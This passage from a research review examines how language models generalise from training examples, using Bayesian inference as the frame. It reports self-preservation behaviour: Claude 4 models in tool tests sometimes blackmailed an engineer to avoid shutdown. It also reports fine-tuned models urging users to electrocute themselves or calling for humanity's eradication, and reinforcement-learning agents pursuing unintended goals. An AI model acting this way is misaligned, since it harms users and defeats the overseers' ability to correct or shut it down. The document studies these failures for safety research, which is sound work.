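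But memorisation may not explain everything. Some researchers found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Others suggest that the training procedure reinforces habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code, so that they appear more often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so part of a reported gain may reflect a low starting score. The studies used different prompts, models and training settings, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

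*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) addresses the dispute by applying this training to versions of a model saved at different stages of its development. Early versions from pretraining barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, but little with random ones. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only with versions from mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning. This fits the idea that the rewards bring out something the model has already learned, whether that is a way of reasoning or a store of answers. In either case, the training example doesn't work as it does in the number game, where the learner uses it to infer which concept someone has in mind.

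### Puzzles with new rules

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to use rules a model hasn't seen before, so that it can't solve a puzzle by remembering the rule. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

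AI systems now do well on both. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winning system solved 91.25 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent for last year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, results depend on whether a model can keep its reasoning between moves.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, with reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
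| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may therefore score low in this set-up because it lost track of its evidence, not because it couldn't infer the rules.

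Some of the successful methods look like a search through hypotheses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an earlier version of Astra wrote the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used them to plan. That version needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system that tests its ideas about a game with a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

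These results show that models can do more than recognise a task they have practised, but not that they work without a prior. The designers of ARC-AGI build its tasks from basic knowledge that people share, so a new rule can be a new combination of familiar parts. A Bayesian learner can infer such a rule if its hypothesis space includes every combination of those parts, as in the probabilistic language of thought that Loo and colleagues compared with GPT-4. Such a learner can give a rule a prior probability before meeting it for the first time.

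Even with a suitable hypothesis space, a learner still has to find the right hypothesis in it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain each puzzle and produces an approximate Bayesian distribution over answers. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The low score could reflect missing parts, a limited search or both, but approximating Bayesian inference doesn't by itself make a good solver.

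ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't fit the assumption that examples are drawn at random from the concept, because the player chooses what to test, as in Wason's task with number triples. The player's observations can eliminate rules, but the size principle then doesn't justify favouring the narrowest rule left.

### When thousands of examples carry the evidence of a few

Fine-tuning examples are rarely independent. Often the same few people write them, or a single language model generates them from one set of instructions, so they may share a subject, a tone and a layout that have nothing to do with the intended concept.

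Suppose developers want a model to answer all questions briefly. They ask one author to write 1,000 training examples, and the author happens to write only about tax. The examples fit both the intended concept, "answer every question briefly", and a narrower one, "answer tax questions briefly". If one question in 50 concerns tax, a randomly drawn example that turns out to be about tax favours the narrow concept by 50 to 1. A learner that treats all 1,000 examples as independent multiplies these odds together and favours the narrow concept by 50^1000 to 1.

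But the author chose the subject only once. If one author in 50 would have chosen tax, the whole set favours the narrow concept by just 50 to 1. A learner that started 1,000 to 1 in favour of the broad concept should still favour it by 20 to 1. Navarro and colleagues' beer drinker faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they estimate an average from related observations, such as the test scores of pupils in one class. If every pair of observations has correlation ρ, then n of them are worth only

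n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 examples are worth about 8.5 independent ones, and 5,000 are worth about 10. However many more the developers add, the total never exceeds 10. The formula doesn't apply directly to choosing between concepts, but it illustrates how a large data set can contain little evidence.

Fine-tuning doesn't correct for examples having the same author. The usual training loss adds up a separate term for each example, just as a Bayesian learner adds up log likelihoods for independent examples. If the network responded as a Bayesian learner would, it should become extremely sure of the narrowest concept it could represent. That would make emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples lead to broad bad behaviour, very hard to explain.

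However, the training algorithm changes a network's weights a lot when the model predicts an example badly and only a little when it predicts it well. After training on a few hundred short answers about tax, the model may predict the rest so well that they hardly change its weights. Both the broad and the narrow concept predict those answers, so the remaining examples do little to decide between them. How the model then answers questions about cooking may depend more on what it learned in pretraining than on whether the developers used 500 examples or 5,000.

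Repetition makes the number of examples even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues filled each batch of training data with 128 copies of their one problem and had the model attempt each copy eight times, so every training step involved 1,024 attempts. Within 100 steps, the model was solving the problem almost every time. A Bayesian learner would have nothing more to learn from a problem whose answer it already knew, but the model's average score on the six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540, after more than 1.5 million attempts.

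The attempts did vary, because part of the training encouraged varied responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward for solving the one problem kept this exploration from going wrong. By step 1,860, the model's solution to the training problem mixed correct steps with gibberish in several languages, but its solutions to the test problems were still readable and mostly correct. The model's output on the training example was therefore a poor guide to the concept it had inferred.

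Training on more examples can even give worse results than training on one. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on all 1,209 problems after replacing 90 per cent of the answers with random wrong ones. About 120 problems still had correct answers, but the model scored 67.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 72.8 per cent after training on the sail problem alone.

### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

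A model that applied Bayes' rule to both its training data and its prompt should draw the same conclusions from the same facts in either place. But in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash could work back from a description to a fictional celebrity's name when the facts were in its prompt, but almost never could after ordinary fine-tuning on them.

The model failed to give the right name after fine-tuning on sentences that all put the name before the description, but it succeeded when the same sentences were in its prompt. The difference must come from how the model learned the facts, since the sentences and their order were the same. A supporter of the Bayesian view could reply that the fine-tuned model might have correctly inferred that names come first in such texts, because seeing only that order would be a suspicious coincidence if the order were random. But the prompt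 contained the same evidence for that inference, and the model still gave the right name.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the gap. They put the training material in a model's prompt, had the model draw inferences from it, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. For example, a model given "X directed Y" can write "The director of Y was X". Models fine-tuned on the expanded data generalised better on several kinds of test.

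An ideal Bayesian learner would gain nothing from added sentences that follow from facts it already has, because they can't change its posterior. If X is the original data and z follows from it, then p(z | X, h) is 1 for every hypothesis h that is still possible, so p(h | X, z) equals p(h | X). The added sentences help a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning on a fact doesn't reliably teach the model what follows from it. The amount of evidence such a model gets therefore depends on how the examples express the information as well as on what they imply.

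Wang and colleagues' experiments allow a similar comparison for an ability instead of a fact. They put the sail problem in the prompt, with a solution the model had written itself, and left the weights unchanged. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen improved from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent on MATH500, nearly as much as after reinforcement learning on the same problem (79.2 per cent). The smaller version scored 59.0 per cent with the prompt and 72.8 per cent after training. Four standard examples from Qwen's test materials helped both versions less than the single sail problem did.

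## When the inferred concept is not the intended one

Whether a model meets its examples in a prompt or in training, they can't help it choose between two concepts that agree on all of them. Suppose developers want to teach a concept h, and a rival concept g gives the same label in every training case. If the developers picked the cases without regard to the concept, both h and g give each correct label a probability of 1. After n cases, the odds are

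p(h | cases) / p(g | cases) = [p(h) / p(g)] × (1/1)^n = p(h) / p(g).

If the intended concept and an unintended one imply the same label for every example, more examples of the same kind won't change the odds between them. A few wrong labels won't either, because a wrong label is equally improbable under both concepts. The concept the learner infers therefore depends only on its prior, which the developers of a neural network can't set directly.

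Under strong sampling, the size principle favours the smaller concept, whichever one the developers intended.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward, but an agent that just went right would have earned as much. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its goal is the wrong one.

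*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result with the coin in the middle of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained their own agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 new ones with the coin in random places. The agent reached the coin in 59.1 per cent of the new levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a program that only moved right and jumped at random, so the agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

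The goal "get to the wall at the end" also fitted the training levels, as did "go right" and "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues' agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward to expect. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The two parts had therefore inferred different concepts from the same levels, and neither was the intended one. A learner with a single posterior over goals wouldn't use one concept to choose moves and another to estimate reward.

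In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training rewards had favoured neither colour nor shape, so the agent's preference for colour acts as a prior that nobody chose.

The algebra doesn't account for how networks can keep a goal that the training examples contradict. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. A Bayesian learner that considered only "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" would drop the second goal as soon as it found cheese anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. A slightly wrong goal still earns most of the reward, so training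 does little to correct it.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known case in language models is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

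These answers were a minority. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found them in 20 per cent of responses to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of responses to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Even on the eight questions, "harm people" describes only one answer in five, so no simple concept fits the model's behaviour well.

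As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on secure code, and it didn't show the broad misbehaviour (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). In a second control, the assistant wrote nearly the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it as material for a security course, and the misbehaviour largely disappeared. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain the effect by themselves.

By the size principle, a learner that treated these examples as random draws should settle on "write insecure code", just as it would settle on "answer tax questions briefly" in the earlier example.

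But researchers usually compute the fine-tuning loss only on the assistant's answers, not on the user's requests. Domingues and colleagues trained their models this way. The requests then resemble numbers drawn from a bag without regard to the concept. Their topic provides no evidence about how far the behaviour extends, and the narrow and broad concepts predict the answers equally well. The odds between them therefore stay at the prior, as they did for "go right" and "get the coin".

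### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation of what would make the broad concept more plausible beforehand. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to. The theory predicts that training on a request x and answer y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

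Someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, and few characters in books or on the internet are malicious only when they program. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three characters. After an ordinary request, the careful character writes flawed code 5 per cent of the time, while the other two do so 90 per cent of the time. When the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, all three provide it 90 per cent of the time.

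| Character | Prior | After three flawed answers to ordinary requests | After three flawed answers for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.989 | 0.015 | 0.989 |
| Malicious in everything | 0.010 | 0.895 | 0.010 |
| Malicious only in code | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.001 |

Three ordinary examples make the malicious character the most probable, whereas the teaching examples do not change the probabilities. More insecure code would make the careful character's probability negligible but would not change the 10 to 1 odds between the other two. With these numbers, the model would behave badly far more often than Betley and colleagues' model did, so the theory needs either a prior less favourable to the malicious character or a malicious character that often behaves normally.

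Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other surprising results. A model fine-tuned on archaic bird names said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The theory also accounts for inoculation prompting, in which the training request explicitly asks for the bad behaviour so that the answer no longer suggests bad intentions. Marks and colleagues find the theory useful but are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

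### Wrong answers that the model doesn't believe

If a training example is evidence about a character, an absurdly wrong answer should be stronger evidence than a small mistake. An honest assistant can make a mistake in arithmetic, but it is unlikely to give an answer that it can easily tell is false.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4 per cent after training on the mildest mathematical errors and more than 60 per cent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model preferred the true answer, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions.

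They then taught the model 12 false facts about the world in two ways. For one set of training examples, they told the model generating them to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they told the generating model that the fact was true and described a world in which it was. They removed these instructions before training. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Under both methods, misalignment was generally higher when the trained model's internal activity still marked the true version as true.

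The persona selection model fits these results well, because an honest character can repeat a falsehood that it believes. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to a conflict between the model's statements and what it represents as true, which needn't involve a character. The wording of the two sets of examples could also have contributed, since it differed enough for a simple word-counting program to tell them apart.

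### Is there one malicious character?

A model that had adopted a malicious character should show that character consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on versions of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had fine-tuned on six kinds of bad examples. They gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled. The table also shows how often at least one of ten answers to a question was harmful.

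| Fine-tuned on | Chose the misaligned description | At least one harmful answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models in the bottom three rows were harmful but always identified with the aligned system. They also tended to disown their harmful answers. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its very harmful answers next to an alternative, it picked its own only 14 per cent of the time.

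A defender of the persona selection model could say that these models had adopted a character that lies about itself. That would explain the answers, but the theory doesn't explain why bad legal advice should suggest a liar and bad medical advice an openly malicious character. If theorists can choose a different character for each result after seeing it, critics can object as they did to freely chosen priors. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. In the models' internal activity, the directions for the two sets of traits were nearly independent.

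Domingues and colleagues found similar variety in the models' behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 per cent differed on at least one kind of misbehaviour by more than a fifth of its possible range. After training on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions was 0.00, although discriminatory answers increased elsewhere. So the original insecure-code experiment is no longer a typical example, at least for these models and this training method.

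The original model also matters a great deal. Averaged over the data sets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B moved more than halfway from its original behaviour to the worst possible score, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. A Bayesian could attribute this to different priors, but it could also be an artefact of the training method. Domingues and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may not have affected the relevant parts of the Qwen model.

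### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf tested more directly whether a persona causes the misbehaviour by comparing two explanations. In one, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who is speaking. In the other, training changes the weights to suit a narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

To find a persona inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had the model process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. He repeated this for code and three other subjects, and the differences lay in largely the same few directions each time. Together these directions form what he calls a persona subspace. It existed before he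 fine-tuned the model on anything harmful.

He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its internal activity at every step. None of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent without the intervention and 27.5 per cent when he removed a random subspace of the same size instead. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

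This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Its score for giving such advice on the training topic fell from 0.902 to zero. This result is consistent with the persona selection model, since both the narrow and the broad behaviour would come from the same character, but it is also consistent with the explanation that a model can't generalise a lesson it hasn't learned. And because Nadaf took the subspace from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, his experiment doesn't show that the persona formed in pretraining, as Marks and colleagues' theory requires.

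Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. Either other parts of the network were also producing the behaviour by then, or the later intervention was weaker.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support the role of personas with evidence from four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. The researchers made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time by strengthening single features, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal by weakening them. Fine-tuning on documents written by people didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and answers based on the same content did. That makes sense if only the Assistant's own answers are evidence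 about the Assistant, but the requests and answers also look more like the test questions than the documents do, so similarity could explain the result too.

### Spreading bad examples over more subjects

A Bayesian learner should generalise more broadly from harmful examples in several subjects than from the same number in one. If an assistant gives harmful answers about code, medicine, finance and sport, it cannot be malicious only in code, and a character who is malicious in exactly these four subjects is unlikely to begin with.

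Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed, spread it over one, two or four subjects, and measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. With four subjects, it rose by 128 units on average, compared with 116 when he trained a separate model on each subject and added up their weight changes. A Bayesian would expect a difference in this direction.

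But an equally varied mixture of harmless data also raised this log-probability, by 115 units, so most of the rise was not due to the bad examples. Fine-tuning also made harmless answers more probable, and when Nadaf took this into account, the mixture no longer did better than the added weight changes. The models' answers are also inconclusive. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 15 per cent for single-subject models, but this difference could be due to chance. A model trained on only code and finance gave them 41 per cent of the time.

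The teaching control also gave a less clear result in this model than in GPT-4o. In the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards harmful answers than the same code for a class did, as the inference account predicts. But ordinary chat data pushed it further that way than either. After 375 steps, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of the time, and the models trained on the teaching version between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent. So the best evidence that models respond to the speaker's apparent intentions may not hold for every model.

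### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar cases. They took the internal activity that a test prompt produced in a model before fine-tuning and compared it with the average for the training prompts. The distance is

d = 1 − cos(a, c),

where a is the list of numbers for the test prompt, c is the average list for the training prompts, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

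The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts with similar distances and reported the layer with the best result. Both choices tend to raise a correlation, although the same pattern appeared in many other layers. For the three data sets of bad advice, distance also partly measured how open-ended a prompt was, because a request for advice is closer to the training data than a request for a translation and leaves more room for harm. The researchers didn't find this problem with insecure code.

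In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers would be from the activity each question had produced in the model before fine-tuning. Their predictions explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation. Much of a model's response to bad examples therefore depends on something in place before it sees them, but these experiments do not show whether that is a prior or a measure of similarity.

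The format of the training examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. In one rewritten medical example, the assistant wrote a function to decide whether someone could donate blood. The advice versions caused more misalignment than the code versions, and changing the format alone reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. An exemplar-based learner would show this pattern, because most of the test questions look more like requests for advice. A Bayesian could reply that a faulty function is weaker evidence of malice than bad advice to a patient, because honest programmers often write faulty functions.

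A Bayesian account can also explain the decline with distance, because averaging over hypotheses produces the same pattern when the learner is unsure how far the bad behaviour extends. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.5 to "harmful in code", 0.3 to "harmful in all technical matters" and 0.2 to "harmful in everything". It should then expect a harmful answer with probability 1 for code, 0.5 for a question about wiring a plug and 0.2 for one about a birthday present. Shepard explained his generalisation curve in the same way. Li and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but not against a learner that averages over narrower and broader hypotheses.

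They also compared fine-tuned models with models they had simply told to be evil. On 2,000 ordinary prompts, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 for the same four models with the evil instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely among the models given the evil instruction.

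| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The evil instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning in Olmo, but nearly the opposite pattern in Gemma. The comparison shows that fine-tuning and prompting affect most of these models differently. Anyone who expects a single prior to describe both would have to explain this difference.

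A further result casts doubt on the idea that all emergent misalignment involves the same persona. Li and colleagues looked for the direction in each model's internal activity that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent. Nadaf had found that three separately trained models shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from bad advice, so they shared a format as well as a tendency to cause harm.

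### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offer an explanation based on training itself. They compare the broad solution, in which the model is harmful in general, with a narrow one, in which it is harmful only on the training topic. As *Follow the Gradient* summarises their argument, the broad solution has a lower loss, is more stable and has more influence on the kind of text the model learned from in pretraining.

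A Bayesian can treat this as an account of where the prior comes from. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for when a network memorises, a difference in loss is weighed against a penalty for complexity. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, only the penalty separates them. A model that is harmful only in code has to learn both the harmful behaviour and when to withhold it, whereas a model that is harmful in general has to learn only the behaviour. The same reasoning would explain why the CoinRun agent learned to go right, if that is easier for a network to learn than finding a coin.

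Zhang and colleagues changed how the learning rate rose and fell during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They were looking for a narrower solution, a version that learned the training data at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. With at least 200 test questions, the largest difference in behaviour between two such versions was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. A narrow solution may still exist, since they tried only one model, one data set and one kind of change.

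They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree. The second result is hard to explain with the persona selection model, because a helpful answer about chemistry is no evidence of a malicious character. Further training of any kind may undo some of what a model learned in its safety training, and this could also account for part of the misalignment in other experiments.

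The breadth of the effect also depends on which parts of the network change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured unsafe answers about others. The two rates followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on other subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers 84 per cent of the time on the training subject does so 69 per cent of the time on the other. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line described all five models. Training for longer or with a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, so unsafe behaviour rose or fell in both subjects together.

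Changing only the last three layers made the line flatter. When the researchers trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, β was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they changed only the first three layers. Both cases used the same training examples, which implied the same things about the speaker. To predict how far a model will generalise, an account must therefore include both the evidence in the examples and which concepts the training method makes easy to learn.

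### Prompts that would separate the accounts

Most of these experiments changed the training data and tested the models on whatever questions were available. Researchers could learn more by choosing test prompts that a model with a malicious character would answer differently from a model that generalises by similarity to its training data.

Researchers would need two numbers for each prompt. The first is the prompt's distance from the training data, which Li and colleagues' method gives. The second is how harmful a malicious character's answer would be, which researchers could estimate by telling the original model to play such a character and scoring its answer. They could then choose pairs of prompts that match on one number and differ on the other. The table gives the predictions for a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

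| Pair of test prompts | If the model has inferred a malicious character | If it generalises by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Equally far from the training data, but the character answers only one of them harmfully | More harm on that one | About equal harm |
| The character answers both equally harmfully, but one is closer to the training data | About equal harm | More harm on the closer one |
| One medical question, asked as a request for advice and as a function to complete | About equal harm | More harm in the function |

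Li and colleagues already have both numbers for the 2,000 ordinary prompts they gave to four models, so they could run a first version of this test without training anything new. The instruction should describe several characters, because insecure code might equally suggest someone careless or sarcastic. A careless character would give bad advice about medicines but wouldn't call for humanity to be eradicated.

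These prompts wouldn't distinguish similarity from hypothesis averaging, since a learner that is unsure how far the harm extends would also do more harm close to the training data. To distinguish them, the researchers would have to add evidence, for example by fine-tuning one model on insecure code alone and another on the same amount of data with a few harmful answers about gardening mixed in, then asking both about music history or another subject far from both code and gardening. A harmful answer about gardening rules out every concept limited to technical matters, so a Bayesian learner should become more harmful about music too. A learner that relies on similarity should change very little, because neither kind of example resembles the question.

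## Choosing training cases so that the intended concept wins

If models infer concepts roughly as Bayesian learners do, developers should be able to use the theory to choose better training examples. They could add cases that fit one rival concept but not another, change what an existing case implies, or state the intended concept and the reasons for it. They could also have the model ask a person when it can't tell which concept the developers intended. How well these methods work is a further test of the theory.

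### Cases on which the rivals disagree

Suppose a learner initially considers "go right" 1,000 times as plausible as the intended goal, "get the coin", and one reward signal in 100 is wrong. Even 10,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end leave these odds unchanged. If the developers then put the coin in the middle of a level, the observed reward has a probability of 0.99 under the intended goal and 0.01 under "go right", so that level shifts the odds toward the intended goal by a factor of 99. After two such levels, the intended goal is ahead by almost 10 to 1.

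Networks need more than two deciding cases. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made their agent miss it much less often, but a few per cent of 100,000 levels is still thousands of deciding cases. One likely reason is that training reduces the average loss. If a network gives the correct answer to one deciding case a probability of 0.01, its loss on that case is 6.6 bits, which adds less than 0.001 bits to the average over 10,000 cases. The network can also learn a rare deciding case as an exception and keep the wrong concept for everything else.

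*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a way to find the deciding cases without developers having to think of them. Suppose every waterbird in the training photographs is over water and every land bird is over land, so that either the bird or the background could explain the labels. The method trains several classifiers to fit these photographs, while penalising agreement between them on unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the system. One classifier may then rely on the bird and another on the background. A person labels a few of the photographs on which they disagree, and the method keeps the classifier that does best on those. This can succeed only if one of the classifiers has learned the intended concept and the unlabelled photographs include some waterbirds over land or land birds over water.

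A training case chosen to decide between concepts rules out only those that conflict with it, so other unintended concepts may still fit the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Conditional misalignment* by training models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. When the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python strings, the rates rose to 25 per cent for GPT-4o and 43 per cent for GPT-4.1.

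A Bayesian learner would behave in much the same way. The helpful conversations rule out "harmful in everything" but not "harmful when the request looks like programming", because none of their requests looks like programming. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't help. To rule out the second concept, developers would need harmless answers to requests that do look like programming.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. After training on a set in which 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned from the harmless recipes that most recipes were safe, so it treated fish as the cue to cause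 harm.

Safety training can leave the same kind of gap by accident. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as one for sending email. Those examples were equally consistent with "behave well" and "behave well in conversations". In tests where the model had tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers then added descriptions of tools to some of the training conversations and made the instructions more varied. The tools were of no use for the requests, but the model's behaviour in the tests improved slightly faster than before. This is what one would expect if the conversations without tools had failed to rule out the narrower concept, but the more varied instructions could also explain it.

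### Changing what a case implies

Developers can't always remove bad examples, but they can sometimes make them less informative. Suppose a malicious character writes insecure code 90 per cent of the time when the user hasn't asked for it, and a careful character does so 1.8 per cent of the time. The malicious character is 50 times as likely to write such code. If the odds of a malicious character start at 1 to 1,000, two independent examples raise them to 2,500 to 1,000, or 2.5 to 1.

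Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, and the careful character provides it 80 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and two examples move the odds only to about 1 to 790. According to Marks and colleagues, this is why inoculation prompting works. In this method, developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave it out afterwards.

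Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on a harmless pair of habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

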